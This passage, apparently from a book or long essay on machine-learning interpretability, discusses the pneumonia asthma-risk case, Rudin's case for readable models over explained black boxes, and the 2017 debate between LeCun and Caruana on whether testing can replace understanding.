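In the 1990s, researchers, mostly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the safest ones at home. Some of the models learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but a hospital that sent them home for that reason would have put them in danger. The van and the game agents failed when their surroundings changed, and here the change would have come from acting on the model's prediction.

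### Eight models of the same patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 variables that might be relevant to survival, including age, asthma, breathing rate and findings from chest X-rays. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11 per cent of the patients died in hospital.

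One of the eight models was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights, less than a sixth as many as ALVINN. It had 63 inputs, because 17 of the variables were entered twice, once as a measurement and once as a category. A person doing one multiplication a second could calculate its output for one patient in about ten minutes, and any doctor would recognise the names of the inputs. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless called the network a black box, because it was hard to see what it had learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

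The network was opaque even though it was small and its inputs had names. Each input reached the output through eight hidden units, where it mixed with 62 others, and its effects through different units could cancel or reinforce one another. Weights for inputs such as age, sodium and blood pressure also couldn't be printed as meaningful pictures, as Pomerleau had done with ALVINN's weights.

Another model consisted of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules, and a weighted vote settled conflicts between them. Nobody could keep the whole model in mind, but a doctor could read any single rule and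 object to it.

One of the rules people objected to was about asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, from one of the project's datasets, the rule learner learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The 1997 paper does not mention this rule, so the story comes from later accounts by Caruana, who took part in the project. The evidence for the pattern does not depend on anyone's memory, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients.

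### A sound prediction and a dangerous policy

The doctors told the researchers that the rule probably reflected a true pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives their reasoning. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

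A model trained on these records estimates the risk of death under the care that such patients usually received. If x stands for what doctors know about a patient and c for the kind of care, the model learns

P(death | x) = Σ P(death | x, c) · P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. Someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs a different quantity, P(death | x, home). Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care, that 25 per cent would die at home, and that hospitals give all of them intensive care. The model correctly learns 4 per cent. A policy of sending the lowest-risk patients home then picks the asthma patients first, and their death rate rises to 25 per cent. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 4 per cent more precise.

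Testing on held-out patients can't reveal the problem either, because those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care. Tests of CoinRun agents had the same limitation as long as the coin was at the end of every level.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that, because their database contained only inpatients, they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They considered it unethical to test this by sending randomly chosen patients home. The 1997 paper does not identify a group of patients for whom the assumption fails, but the asthma rule pointed to one.

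The doctors' explanation is plausible, but neither of Caruana's accounts reports a test of it. Everyone in the database had been admitted, so admission alone cannot explain why asthma patients did better than the rest. Faster arrival and intensive care could explain the difference. Doctors may also have admitted asthma patients with pneumonia they would have considered too mild to admit other patients, which would make mild cases more common among the asthma patients in the database. Under any of these explanations, asthma itself would not lower a patient's risk.

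Whether the learned pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would be right to rely on the pattern. The same model is suitable for setting premiums but not for triage.

### Why the network stayed out of the clinic

The project was meant to lead to a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. The researchers decided against them. According to Caruana and colleagues, they reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks certainly had too.

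That was an inference, and Caruana and colleagues report no test of the networks themselves. It would have been easy to switch the asthma input from "no" to "yes" for each patient and see whether the predicted risk fell. The researchers could also have repaired the network by retraining it without asthma patients, removing the asthma input, or relabelling the asthma patients in the data as deaths.

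The researchers held the networks back because they did not know what other faults might need repair. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Someone has to suspect a fault of this kind before they can test for it. A team could have changed each of the 46 variables in turn, but a network can also respond to combinations, and 46 variables make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. A doctor would then have to judge which responses made medical sense.

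The worry turned out to be reasonable, because the 2015 model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. Caruana explains that the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain, so the researchers had seen only part of what was in their data, even with a readable model.

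The accuracy lost by choosing logistic regression over the neural network depended on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77, a large difference. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

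Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the decision that doctors had to make. They had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive, and counted how many of those died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, whether they picked 10 per cent of patients or 60 per cent. The researchers calculated that reliably telling logistic regression apart from one of the other models would take at least 27,000 test patients, and more than two million for some comparisons. On this measure, any accuracy lost by using a readable model was too small to detect in these patients.

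### One curve for each input

The model that Caruana and colleagues used in 2015 is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

where p is the predicted probability of death. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which the researchers call the risk score. β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, each f_j is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the score, and each f_ij is a coloured grid showing the joint effect of two inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no grids.

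A patient's risk can be calculated by reading values off the curves and adding them up. An average risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.2. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old whose other terms cancel out therefore has a score of −1.85, or a risk of 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, raising the score to −0.85 and the risk to 30 per cent.

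The curves can take whatever shape fits the data, so the model is non-linear, but people can still read it. It restricts how inputs combine. In a sum of one curve for x1 and one for x2, the outputs at (5, 1) and (1, 5) must add up to the same total as the outputs at (5, 5) and (1, 1). For the earlier braking network, these totals are 8 and 0, so no such sum can reproduce it, but a single grid for x1 and x2 together can. Caruana and colleagues first fit the curves, then rank all pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and keep the best few. For pneumonia they kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of these pairs is age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, whereas among those without it, risk rises with age.

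The pneumonia model has 56 terms in all. Caruana and colleagues also trained one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 variables. Its AUC and those of its rivals were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
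| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost are opaque because they combine many decision trees. The additive model scores higher than both on pneumonia and 0.0002 lower than LogitBoost on readmission. The comparison does not include a neural network, but Caruana says the additive model is as accurate as the best networks the project trained on the pneumonia data in the 1990s. Adding the reported gap of 0.02 to the logistic regression score gives about 0.86, which is consistent with his claim.

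The pneumonia model has a separate graph for asthma, which shows a lower risk for patients with the condition. A doctor can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it leaves the average prediction unchanged, because the training procedure centres every term on zero.

Caruana warns against removing the asthma variable before training, as opposed to deleting its term afterward. Without the variable, training can shift some of the effect onto related ones, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it is harder to spot. He advises keeping troublesome variables in the data and editing the trained model.

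The edit relies entirely on medical judgement. Nothing in the curve shows that it is misleading, and the records do not contain the correct value because they include no asthma patients treated at home. An edited model will probably score slightly worse on the hospital's own test patients because it ignores a real pattern in the data, so anyone choosing between models by test accuracy alone would tend to prefer the unedited one.

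Some curves are also hard to judge. The risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second may reflect doctors treating the very old differently, but either could be an accident of the data. For heart rate, 91 per cent of patients had the value zero, which turned out to mean "normal or not measured", and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The researchers noticed this only because the curve looked odd. They stress that the curves show correlations, and that retraining with other variables would change them.

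The readmission model has over 4,000 terms, so it is much less readable as a whole. Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients instead of presenting the full model, and sorted the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted probability of readmission of 93 per cent, the list began with 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. As with Lipton's very large tree, a single prediction was easier to follow than the whole model.

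### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a general conclusion from work of this sort in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, engineers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of training an opaque one and explaining it afterwards.

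Rudin takes a post-hoc explanation to be a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. She argues that if the second model matched the black box everywhere, there would be no reason to keep the black box. An explanation worth having alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and Rudin concludes that people cannot trust either model.

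The last step is too quick. For any particular case, an engineer can run both models and see whether they agree, so the disagreements need not stay hidden. Agreement is the more serious difficulty, because two models can give the same output for different reasons, as the two braking networks did. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation of COMPAS could use race as a stand-in for a non-linear effect of the other two. (She says only that this is possible, since the formula is secret.)

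Her argument also covers less than its wording suggests. "Explanations must be wrong" is true of simplified copies presented as replacements for the model. Pomerleau's account of ALVINN left out nearly everything about the network, but what it included was correct. An incomplete explanation can apparently also be enough to find a fault. Rudin herself describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that was responding to the word "portable", which was printed on the images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, and so would "even an explainable model".

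Rudin calls it a myth that readable models necessarily perform worse, a belief that largely explains why people put up with black boxes. She reproduces a well-known diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, and points out that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

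Less accurate rules can also be preferable when some mistakes are worse than others. When Ambrosino and colleagues weighted a missed death and a needless admission equally, their pneumonia rules classed 98.9 per cent of the test patients as low risk and were right 89.9 per cent of the time, but 422 of these low-risk patients died. When they weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily, the rules classed 34.9 per cent as low risk, and 15 of those patients died. Overall accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1 per cent in the low-risk group, so they would have chosen the second set of rules.

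### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example of a readable replacement is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
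4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from records from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the rule list with the smallest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take an absurdly long time, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them in advance, and found the best list for these data in under a minute.

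COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the model with fewer factors have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. The longer COMPAS form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one.

A readable list can still be unfair or wrong. This one predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. But a defence lawyer can see that rule and object to it, and a judge can see that the list doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS also leaves out the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

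However, the comparison is weak evidence about deep learning. By Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. In Burrell's terms, it is opaque through secrecy. The three rules show that courts need not accept a secret formula for this task, and they suggest that a more elaborate model would find little more in the available data.

### Many models that are nearly as good

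Rudin uses what she calls the Rashomon set to explain why a readable model can match an opaque one. The set contains all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. (In the film *Rashomon*, several witnesses give different accounts of the same event.) When data is limited, many models often fit it about equally well. Rudin argues that if the set is large and its members differ from one another, it probably includes some that are simple enough to read.

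One of the eight models in the 1997 pneumonia study was a logistic regression with nine variables and ten parameters. Its error rate was within a percentage point of that of the neural network, which had about 600 parameters. The models also made different mistakes. When five of them each picked the 60 per cent of patients it rated most likely to live, 144 of the patients picked by at least one model died. Of these, 58 had been picked by only one model and 33 by all five.

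The trouble in CoinRun also arose because different models can fit the same data equally well. Rudin treats this as an opportunity, because an expert can then choose a model that is readable and makes sense. Both views are right, but the pneumonia case shows why Rudin's needs some care. All the models in that study learned from the same inpatients, so their similar accuracy is no evidence that any of them was safe for triage. The readable ones did give people a chance to notice that asthma patients were being rated as low risk.

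Rudin presents the argument as a hypothesis, with the words "if this theory holds". A large set of good models may not include a readable one, and people have to find out task by task how often it does.

### Where readable models keep up

Interpretable models do best on tables of named variables. Besides the medical models and the grid, Rudin cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. The black boxes and the interpretable models performed equally well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. She limits her claim to data of this kind, in which each column already means something. Preparing such data can take considerable work. For pneumonia, clinicians reduced more than 250 recorded findings to 46. All these comparisons date from 2018 or earlier. They show that a performance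 gap is not inevitable, but opaque methods have improved since, so one may exist today.

Images are harder, because a rule about single pixels would be useless. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training images stored during training. To classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, the network measures how closely its head and throat resemble a stored head and a stored throat, then adds up the weighted similarities. These similarities determine the output, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they are built from.

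This does make the model more readable, but only partly, because a deep network still computes the features on which the similarities depend. A user can see which two patches the network matched, but not whether it matched them for their colour, texture or lighting. Rudin similarly criticises saliency maps, which show which parts of an image a network focuses on but not how it uses them.

She offers no example of a readable model that matches a black box on text. No readable model comes close to a large language model at writing prose or computer programs, and it's hard to say what the equivalent of a three-rule list would be for these tasks. Her argument is therefore strong for the decisions she mostly writes about, such as bail, credit and hospital admission, but is of little use to an engineer whose system must read documents. She also hasn't shown a match for agents that act on camera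 images or game screens, although some researchers have copied such agents' policies into decision trees. Others reject the demand for readable models altogether and would rely on testing, a position debated publicly in 2017.

Even when an interpretable model would be good enough, building it takes expertise in the subject and often a difficult search, and a company that sells individual predictions has little to gain from publishing a model made of three rules. Rudin therefore suggests that the law ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform. She criticizes European data-protection law for requiring only an explanation, without making clear whether it must be accurate.

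European law has since become more specific. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The Court held that she is entitled to an explanation that allows her to understand and challenge the decision. IDPC, Malta's data-protection authority, reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can tell which of her data it used, and that a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, where the decision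 has legal or similarly serious effects on the person. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* cautions that the delay applies only to particular obligations, so the right in Article 86 may not have been postponed. The words "actually applied" partly meet Rudin's demand for faithfulness, but neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires anyone to replace an opaque model with a readable one.

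## The 2017 debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability

Rudin puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use an opaque model for a serious decision. Other researchers ask only that a model do well in tests. Yann LeCun, one of the best known of them, argued in a public debate in December 2017 that machine learning does not need interpretability. He was Facebook's director of AI research and had done much to develop the convolutional networks used to process images. Caruana argued against him, with the pneumonia patients in mind.

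### What the record supports

The debate took place on 7 December in Long Beach, California, as part of a symposium on interpretability at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. The symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), list five organisers, two of whom, Caruana and Patrice Simard, also took part in the debate. The official listing, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), gives neither a motion nor the sides. We know the question, and which sides LeCun and Caruana took, from written accounts by people who followed the event. These accounts do not place Simard on either side, and one mentions four speakers, so the listing may be incomplete.

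The hosts had already favoured interpretability in their NeurIPS abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They wrote that black-box models would not be enough to make self-driving cars safe, because people need ways to understand the cars' "rare but costly mistakes".

In *My NIPS write up*, a data scientist who attended the debate links to a video of it and recalls how excited the audience was. Written accounts of the arguments give little detail. A summary on Twitter shortened LeCun's comparison with medical trials so much that a statistician accused him of misdescribing how trials work. Someone who had watched the recording then posted a fairer summary. The account below is based on that summary, so the wording is neither LeCun's nor Caruana's.

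According to that viewer, LeCun's main point was that testing is what ultimately matters. Medical researchers test a drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly succeeding. Patients took aspirin long before 1970 without anyone knowing how it worked. Caruana replied that some faults in the testing show up only if people can interpret the results, citing the asthma patients. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

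### Aspirin and the test set

London (2019) develops the medical comparison further in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, which contrasts medical practice with an old ideal for expert systems, the hand-written advice programs of earlier decades. These systems were supposed to justify their advice from a causal model of the subject and principles for applying it. Doctors often cannot justify their own decisions this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and the cardiologist Eric Topol makes the same point about electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, but that clinicians routinely overrate their own ability and undervalue those methods. On this view, a demand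 for explanations could lead to deaths if it keeps a more accurate system out of use.

I think the comparison with drugs is sound, but a drug trial involves more than machine-learning researchers usually mean by testing. Doctors give the drug to patients and see what happens, whereas the pneumonia researchers only compared predictions with existing records. The equivalent of a drug trial would have been to send home the patients the model rated as low risk.

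Suppose a hospital had run such a trial cautiously, beginning with 200 patients. The figures are invented, and those for asthma are the ones used earlier. Ten of the patients have asthma, and the model predicts a 4 per cent risk of death for them when their risk at home is 25 per cent. The other 190 have a risk of 1 per cent, which the model predicts correctly. The model's predictions imply 2.3 deaths, but the hospital should expect 4.4, including 2.5 among the asthma patients.

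That is nearly twice as many deaths as predicted, but the doctors might well not notice, because four or more deaths would occur about one time in five even if the model were right. The fault would stand out much sooner if someone counted the asthma patients separately, and the reason to count them separately is the odd rule about asthma found in a readable model. In its strongest form, Caruana's reply is that testers can learn where to look by reading the model. A large enough trial with a breakdown by every recorded illness would probably find the fault too, but only after some patients had died from a fault that a doctor could have spotted by reading the model.

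### Testing the doctor and the model together

LeCun's standard also doesn't specify whose performance counts. In many serious decisions, a model advises and a person decides, so what matters is how accurate the two are together. *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) uses this point to respond mathematically to the claim that only accuracy matters.

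In their set-up, the model examines its evidence and sends a message to a person, who combines it with evidence of their own. A black box can send only two messages, such as "ill" and "well". An interpretable model can send more. If p_j is the probability of message j when the patient is ill and q_j its probability when the patient is well, the messages carry the information

C = −log min Σ p_j^(1−λ) · q_j^λ,

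where the sum runs over the messages and the minimum over values of λ between 0 and 1. A larger C means that the chance of error falls faster as independent evidence accumulates. Varshney and colleagues prove that dividing the messages more finely increases C, and conclude that a person with an interpretable model makes fewer errors than a person with a black box.

A small example shows why. Half of a doctor's patients are ill, and her own examination is right 70 per cent of the time. The model finds strong signs of illness in 60 per cent of ill patients and strong signs of health in 20 per cent of them. For healthy patients, these figures are reversed. It finds nothing decisive in the remaining 20 per cent of each group. If the model has to report undecided cases as "well", the doctor and the model together make the wrong decision 28 per cent of the time. If it can report them as "unsure",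 she relies on her examination for those patients, and the error rate drops to 26 per cent. C, calculated with natural logarithms, rises from 0.092 to 0.113.

However, the theorem concerns how much a model reports, not whether people can understand how it works. In the example, a completely opaque network that printed "unsure" would do just as well. Varshney and colleagues admit that their mathematics does not distinguish a black box that gives a graded score from a model that people can understand. They also assume that the person's evidence is independent of the model's given the patient's true condition, and that the person combines the two perfectly, which people may not do. Varshney and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who would combine humans and machines only if the machine made the final decision.

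The advice to test the pair survives. It would be compatible with LeCun's position, since it still relies on testing, but it gives explanations a measurable purpose. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* grants that explanations of opaque systems are only approximations but holds that they can still make teams of clinicians and machines more accurate. A trial can settle whether a particular kind of explanation does so.

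### Alchemy and steam engines

LeCun also argued with Ali Rahimi of Google at the same conference. Rahimi, who was receiving an award for work he had published a decade earlier, said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports the comparison, alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and later scientists had to dismantle their theories. Machine-learning researchers can likewise build programs that beat people at Go without knowing why their methods work. Rahimi thought this was not good enough for systems that govern healthcare and influence elections.

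LeCun answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before theorists could explain them. The telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also saw a danger in Rahimi's attitude. Researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that their training would converge. They had turned to methods with better mathematics, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

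The history is a good reply to Rahimi, who was mainly asking for theory, but a weaker one to Caruana, whose complaint is that people cannot inspect how a particular trained network works. The builder of a steam engine had no thermodynamics but could open that engine and follow the steam from valve to piston, so the engine was decomposable in Lipton's terms. Caruana's additive model for pneumonia met his complaint without any new theory of learning.

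Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Six hours after LeCun's post, Rahimi wrote that by rigour he meant simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun agreed that these were good, but warned that neural networks might not have simple theorems, just as no neat formula solves the general problem of three bodies attracting one another. The computer scientist David Abel noted that most of the people he had spoken to at the conference sided with Rahimi, according to KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017), though this was an informal sample. The argument continued after the conference. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 workshop paper by Zico Kolter subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy".

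### People are opaque too

Another defence of black boxes is that people cannot fully explain their own thinking either. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Nature in 2016 that scientists should embrace deep learning without worrying so much about the black box, since they trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician in Paris, said that doctors will offer some reasons for a diagnosis, but that it takes 20 years to make a good doctor because much of what doctors know is not in books. Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, argued in a June 2017 speech that future intelligent computers should not have to explain themselves, since people do a poor job of giving the true reasons for their own decisions. Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) reports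 the speech.

These remarks lead to what philosophers call the double-standard argument. Society lets doctors, judges and drivers make serious decisions even though nobody can inspect their brains and their stated reasons may be wrong. If that is acceptable for people, it is inconsistent to demand more of machines.

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the same symposium as the debate, Lipton (2017) replied that people plainly can explain their actions. Every speaker at the conference, for example, could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected this to lead to a trip to California. Lipton conceded that people are not transparent or decomposable and that they sometimes lie. But he doubted that anyone who says people cannot explain their actions lives by that belief and never asks others for reasons.

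He also points out that people and linear models are interpretable in nearly opposite ways. A linear model is simple, but it produces verbal reasons only if someone adds a post-hoc method, and it doesn't show what in the world makes its predictions true. People are far more complex, but they can give reasons and connect them to how society and the physical world work. The claim that humans are opaque too is therefore true of their mechanism but false, or at least exaggerated, when applied to their reasons.

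Jeff Clune, then a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, used Baldi's comparison to make the opposite point. He told Nature, as a criticism, that the people who build neural networks are no closer to understanding them than they are to understanding a human brain. The comparison alone doesn't show which man is right. Baldi's conclusion also depends on the premise that brains have earned our trust by working well, which is again an argument from performance.

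We may also learn more from a person's record of good performance than from a machine's. In 2014 Clune's team made images that looked to people like random noise or abstract patterns but that networks recognised as objects. A network might take wiggly lines for a starfish, or black and yellow stripes for a school bus. Someone who has watched a person drive well for a year can reasonably assume that stripes will not confuse them, because few drivers would make that mistake, but a network's test score is not enough to safely assume the same. Copies of one network also share its blind spots, whereas a hundred doctors probably have different ones.

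These differences can justify asking more of machines in some respects, but they don't justify comparing a real machine with an imaginary doctor who always knows and states the true grounds of a diagnosis. London's evidence about overconfident clinicians supports the defenders on this point. David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, gave Axios a reason for wanting explanations that does not depend on how well people explain themselves. A person who acts on a machine's advice is responsible for the decision, and he did not want to take that risk without being able to criticise the machine's reasoning.

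### Cheap errors and missing alternatives

Someone can accept that readable models are better, other things being equal, and still say that readability often isn't worth the trade-offs. A program that learns Go can play millions of practice games, and nobody suffers when it loses one. If a film recommendation is bad, the viewer picks another film. In both cases people find out quickly and with little harm whether the system works, so an explanation adds little.

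The other version of this defence is that no readable model works as well. The computer scientists who spoke to Nature said that transparent methods can work on problems already described as abstract facts but are worse at perception, which means extracting facts from raw data. They also argued that things like the weather or the stock market may have no short description. If so, a readable model would have to leave out part of what makes the prediction accurate.

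Two critics in the same article had built alternatives to deep learning. Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge said that deep learning is "just not the answer" for a range of problems in which people need to interpret the result. His Automatic Statistician looks for trends and anomalies in data and writes a report explaining its conclusions. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, had worked with Michael Schmidt on Eureqa, a program that randomly combines mathematical building blocks, repeatedly alters the formulas that best fit the data, and proposes experiments to test them. Using observations of pendulums, it rediscovered laws of Newtonian mechanics. Lipson said that a Eureqa model usually has about a dozen parameters, compared with millions in a neural network.

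Eureqa could find a short formula for a system of pendulums because one exists. There may be no such formula for recognising a pedestrian. Lipson himself was not optimistic about explanation in general. He compared advanced networks to aliens whose eyes have receptors for a fourth colour, and said that at some point explaining their view of the world to us would be "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog".

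Caruana and Rudin both favour readable models but disagree about whether they are generally less accurate. In his 2018 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana accepted that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand. He concluded that this limits the accuracy of the models hospitals can safely use, and offered his additive models as a way to reduce the loss of accuracy. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off. Either way, anyone who claims that no readable model works as well has to establish it by trying to build one, and for tables of patient data such attempts have often shown the claim to be false.

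High accuracy may not be enough even when no alternative exists. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, imagined a network trained on old mammograms labelled by which women later developed breast cancer. It might learn warning signs that no doctor knows about and flag a woman who appears healthy. She would then have to consider a double mastectomy without knowing what the risk factor was. Her doctors could tell her how often such warnings had been right, which is a serious reason to listen, but they could not check whether this one was based on her tissue or on something irrelevant, such as the make of the scanner.

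The amount of human control also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

### What interpretability stands in for

The most radical defence is that the demand for interpretability is confused. *Against Interpretability*, an article by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, attacks the assumption that there is a single black-box problem to solve. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), it argues that words like "interpretability" are imprecise and do not clearly identify what is supposed to be wrong with the algorithms. A natural next step is to name the actual aim and pursue it directly, for example by comparing error rates between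 groups to check for discrimination, or by running a trial to check safety.

Lipton agrees with much of this, though he doesn't oppose explanation. He says researchers propose interpretable models without asking what the people who demand them want, or whether any model of the usual kind could provide it. If a loan applicant objects that the software has no concept of a loan, showing the applicant its weights won't address the objection. He adds that critics blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that readable models share. For example, a linear model can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence either. The pneumonia records support this point, since the readable rules and curves both contained the misleading pattern about asthma.

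*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, gives a good reason to want explanations for some aims. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), they hold that people especially need explanations when they cannot state the problem completely. It may be impossible to foresee every input and output, or a requirement such as fairness may be too abstract to turn into a formula. Measuring the aim directly works only if someone can say what to measure. The Pittsburgh researchers wanted a model that was safe for triage, but the measure they had was the death rate among hospital patients, and they learned by reading one of the model's rules that this measure was not a reliable guide to safety.

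Other aims cannot be met without understanding. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, told Nature that telling cats from dogs does not satisfy him as a scientist, because he wants to be able to say what the difference is. Michael Tyka of Google similarly complained that the knowledge ends up in the network and not in us. Someone who wants to challenge a credit decision also needs to know the reasons for it, however accurate the model is on average.

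Trust is a harder case. *Trust in AI* (2022) takes the opposite view to Innocente's in its subtitle, that people need to interact with a black box to trust it and that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is right at least that people come to trust many things, including other people, by dealing with them. But whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether they should. ALVINN's passengers, for example, could have come to trust it over the miles of grass-lined road before it failed at the bridge.

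### When testing cannot replace understanding

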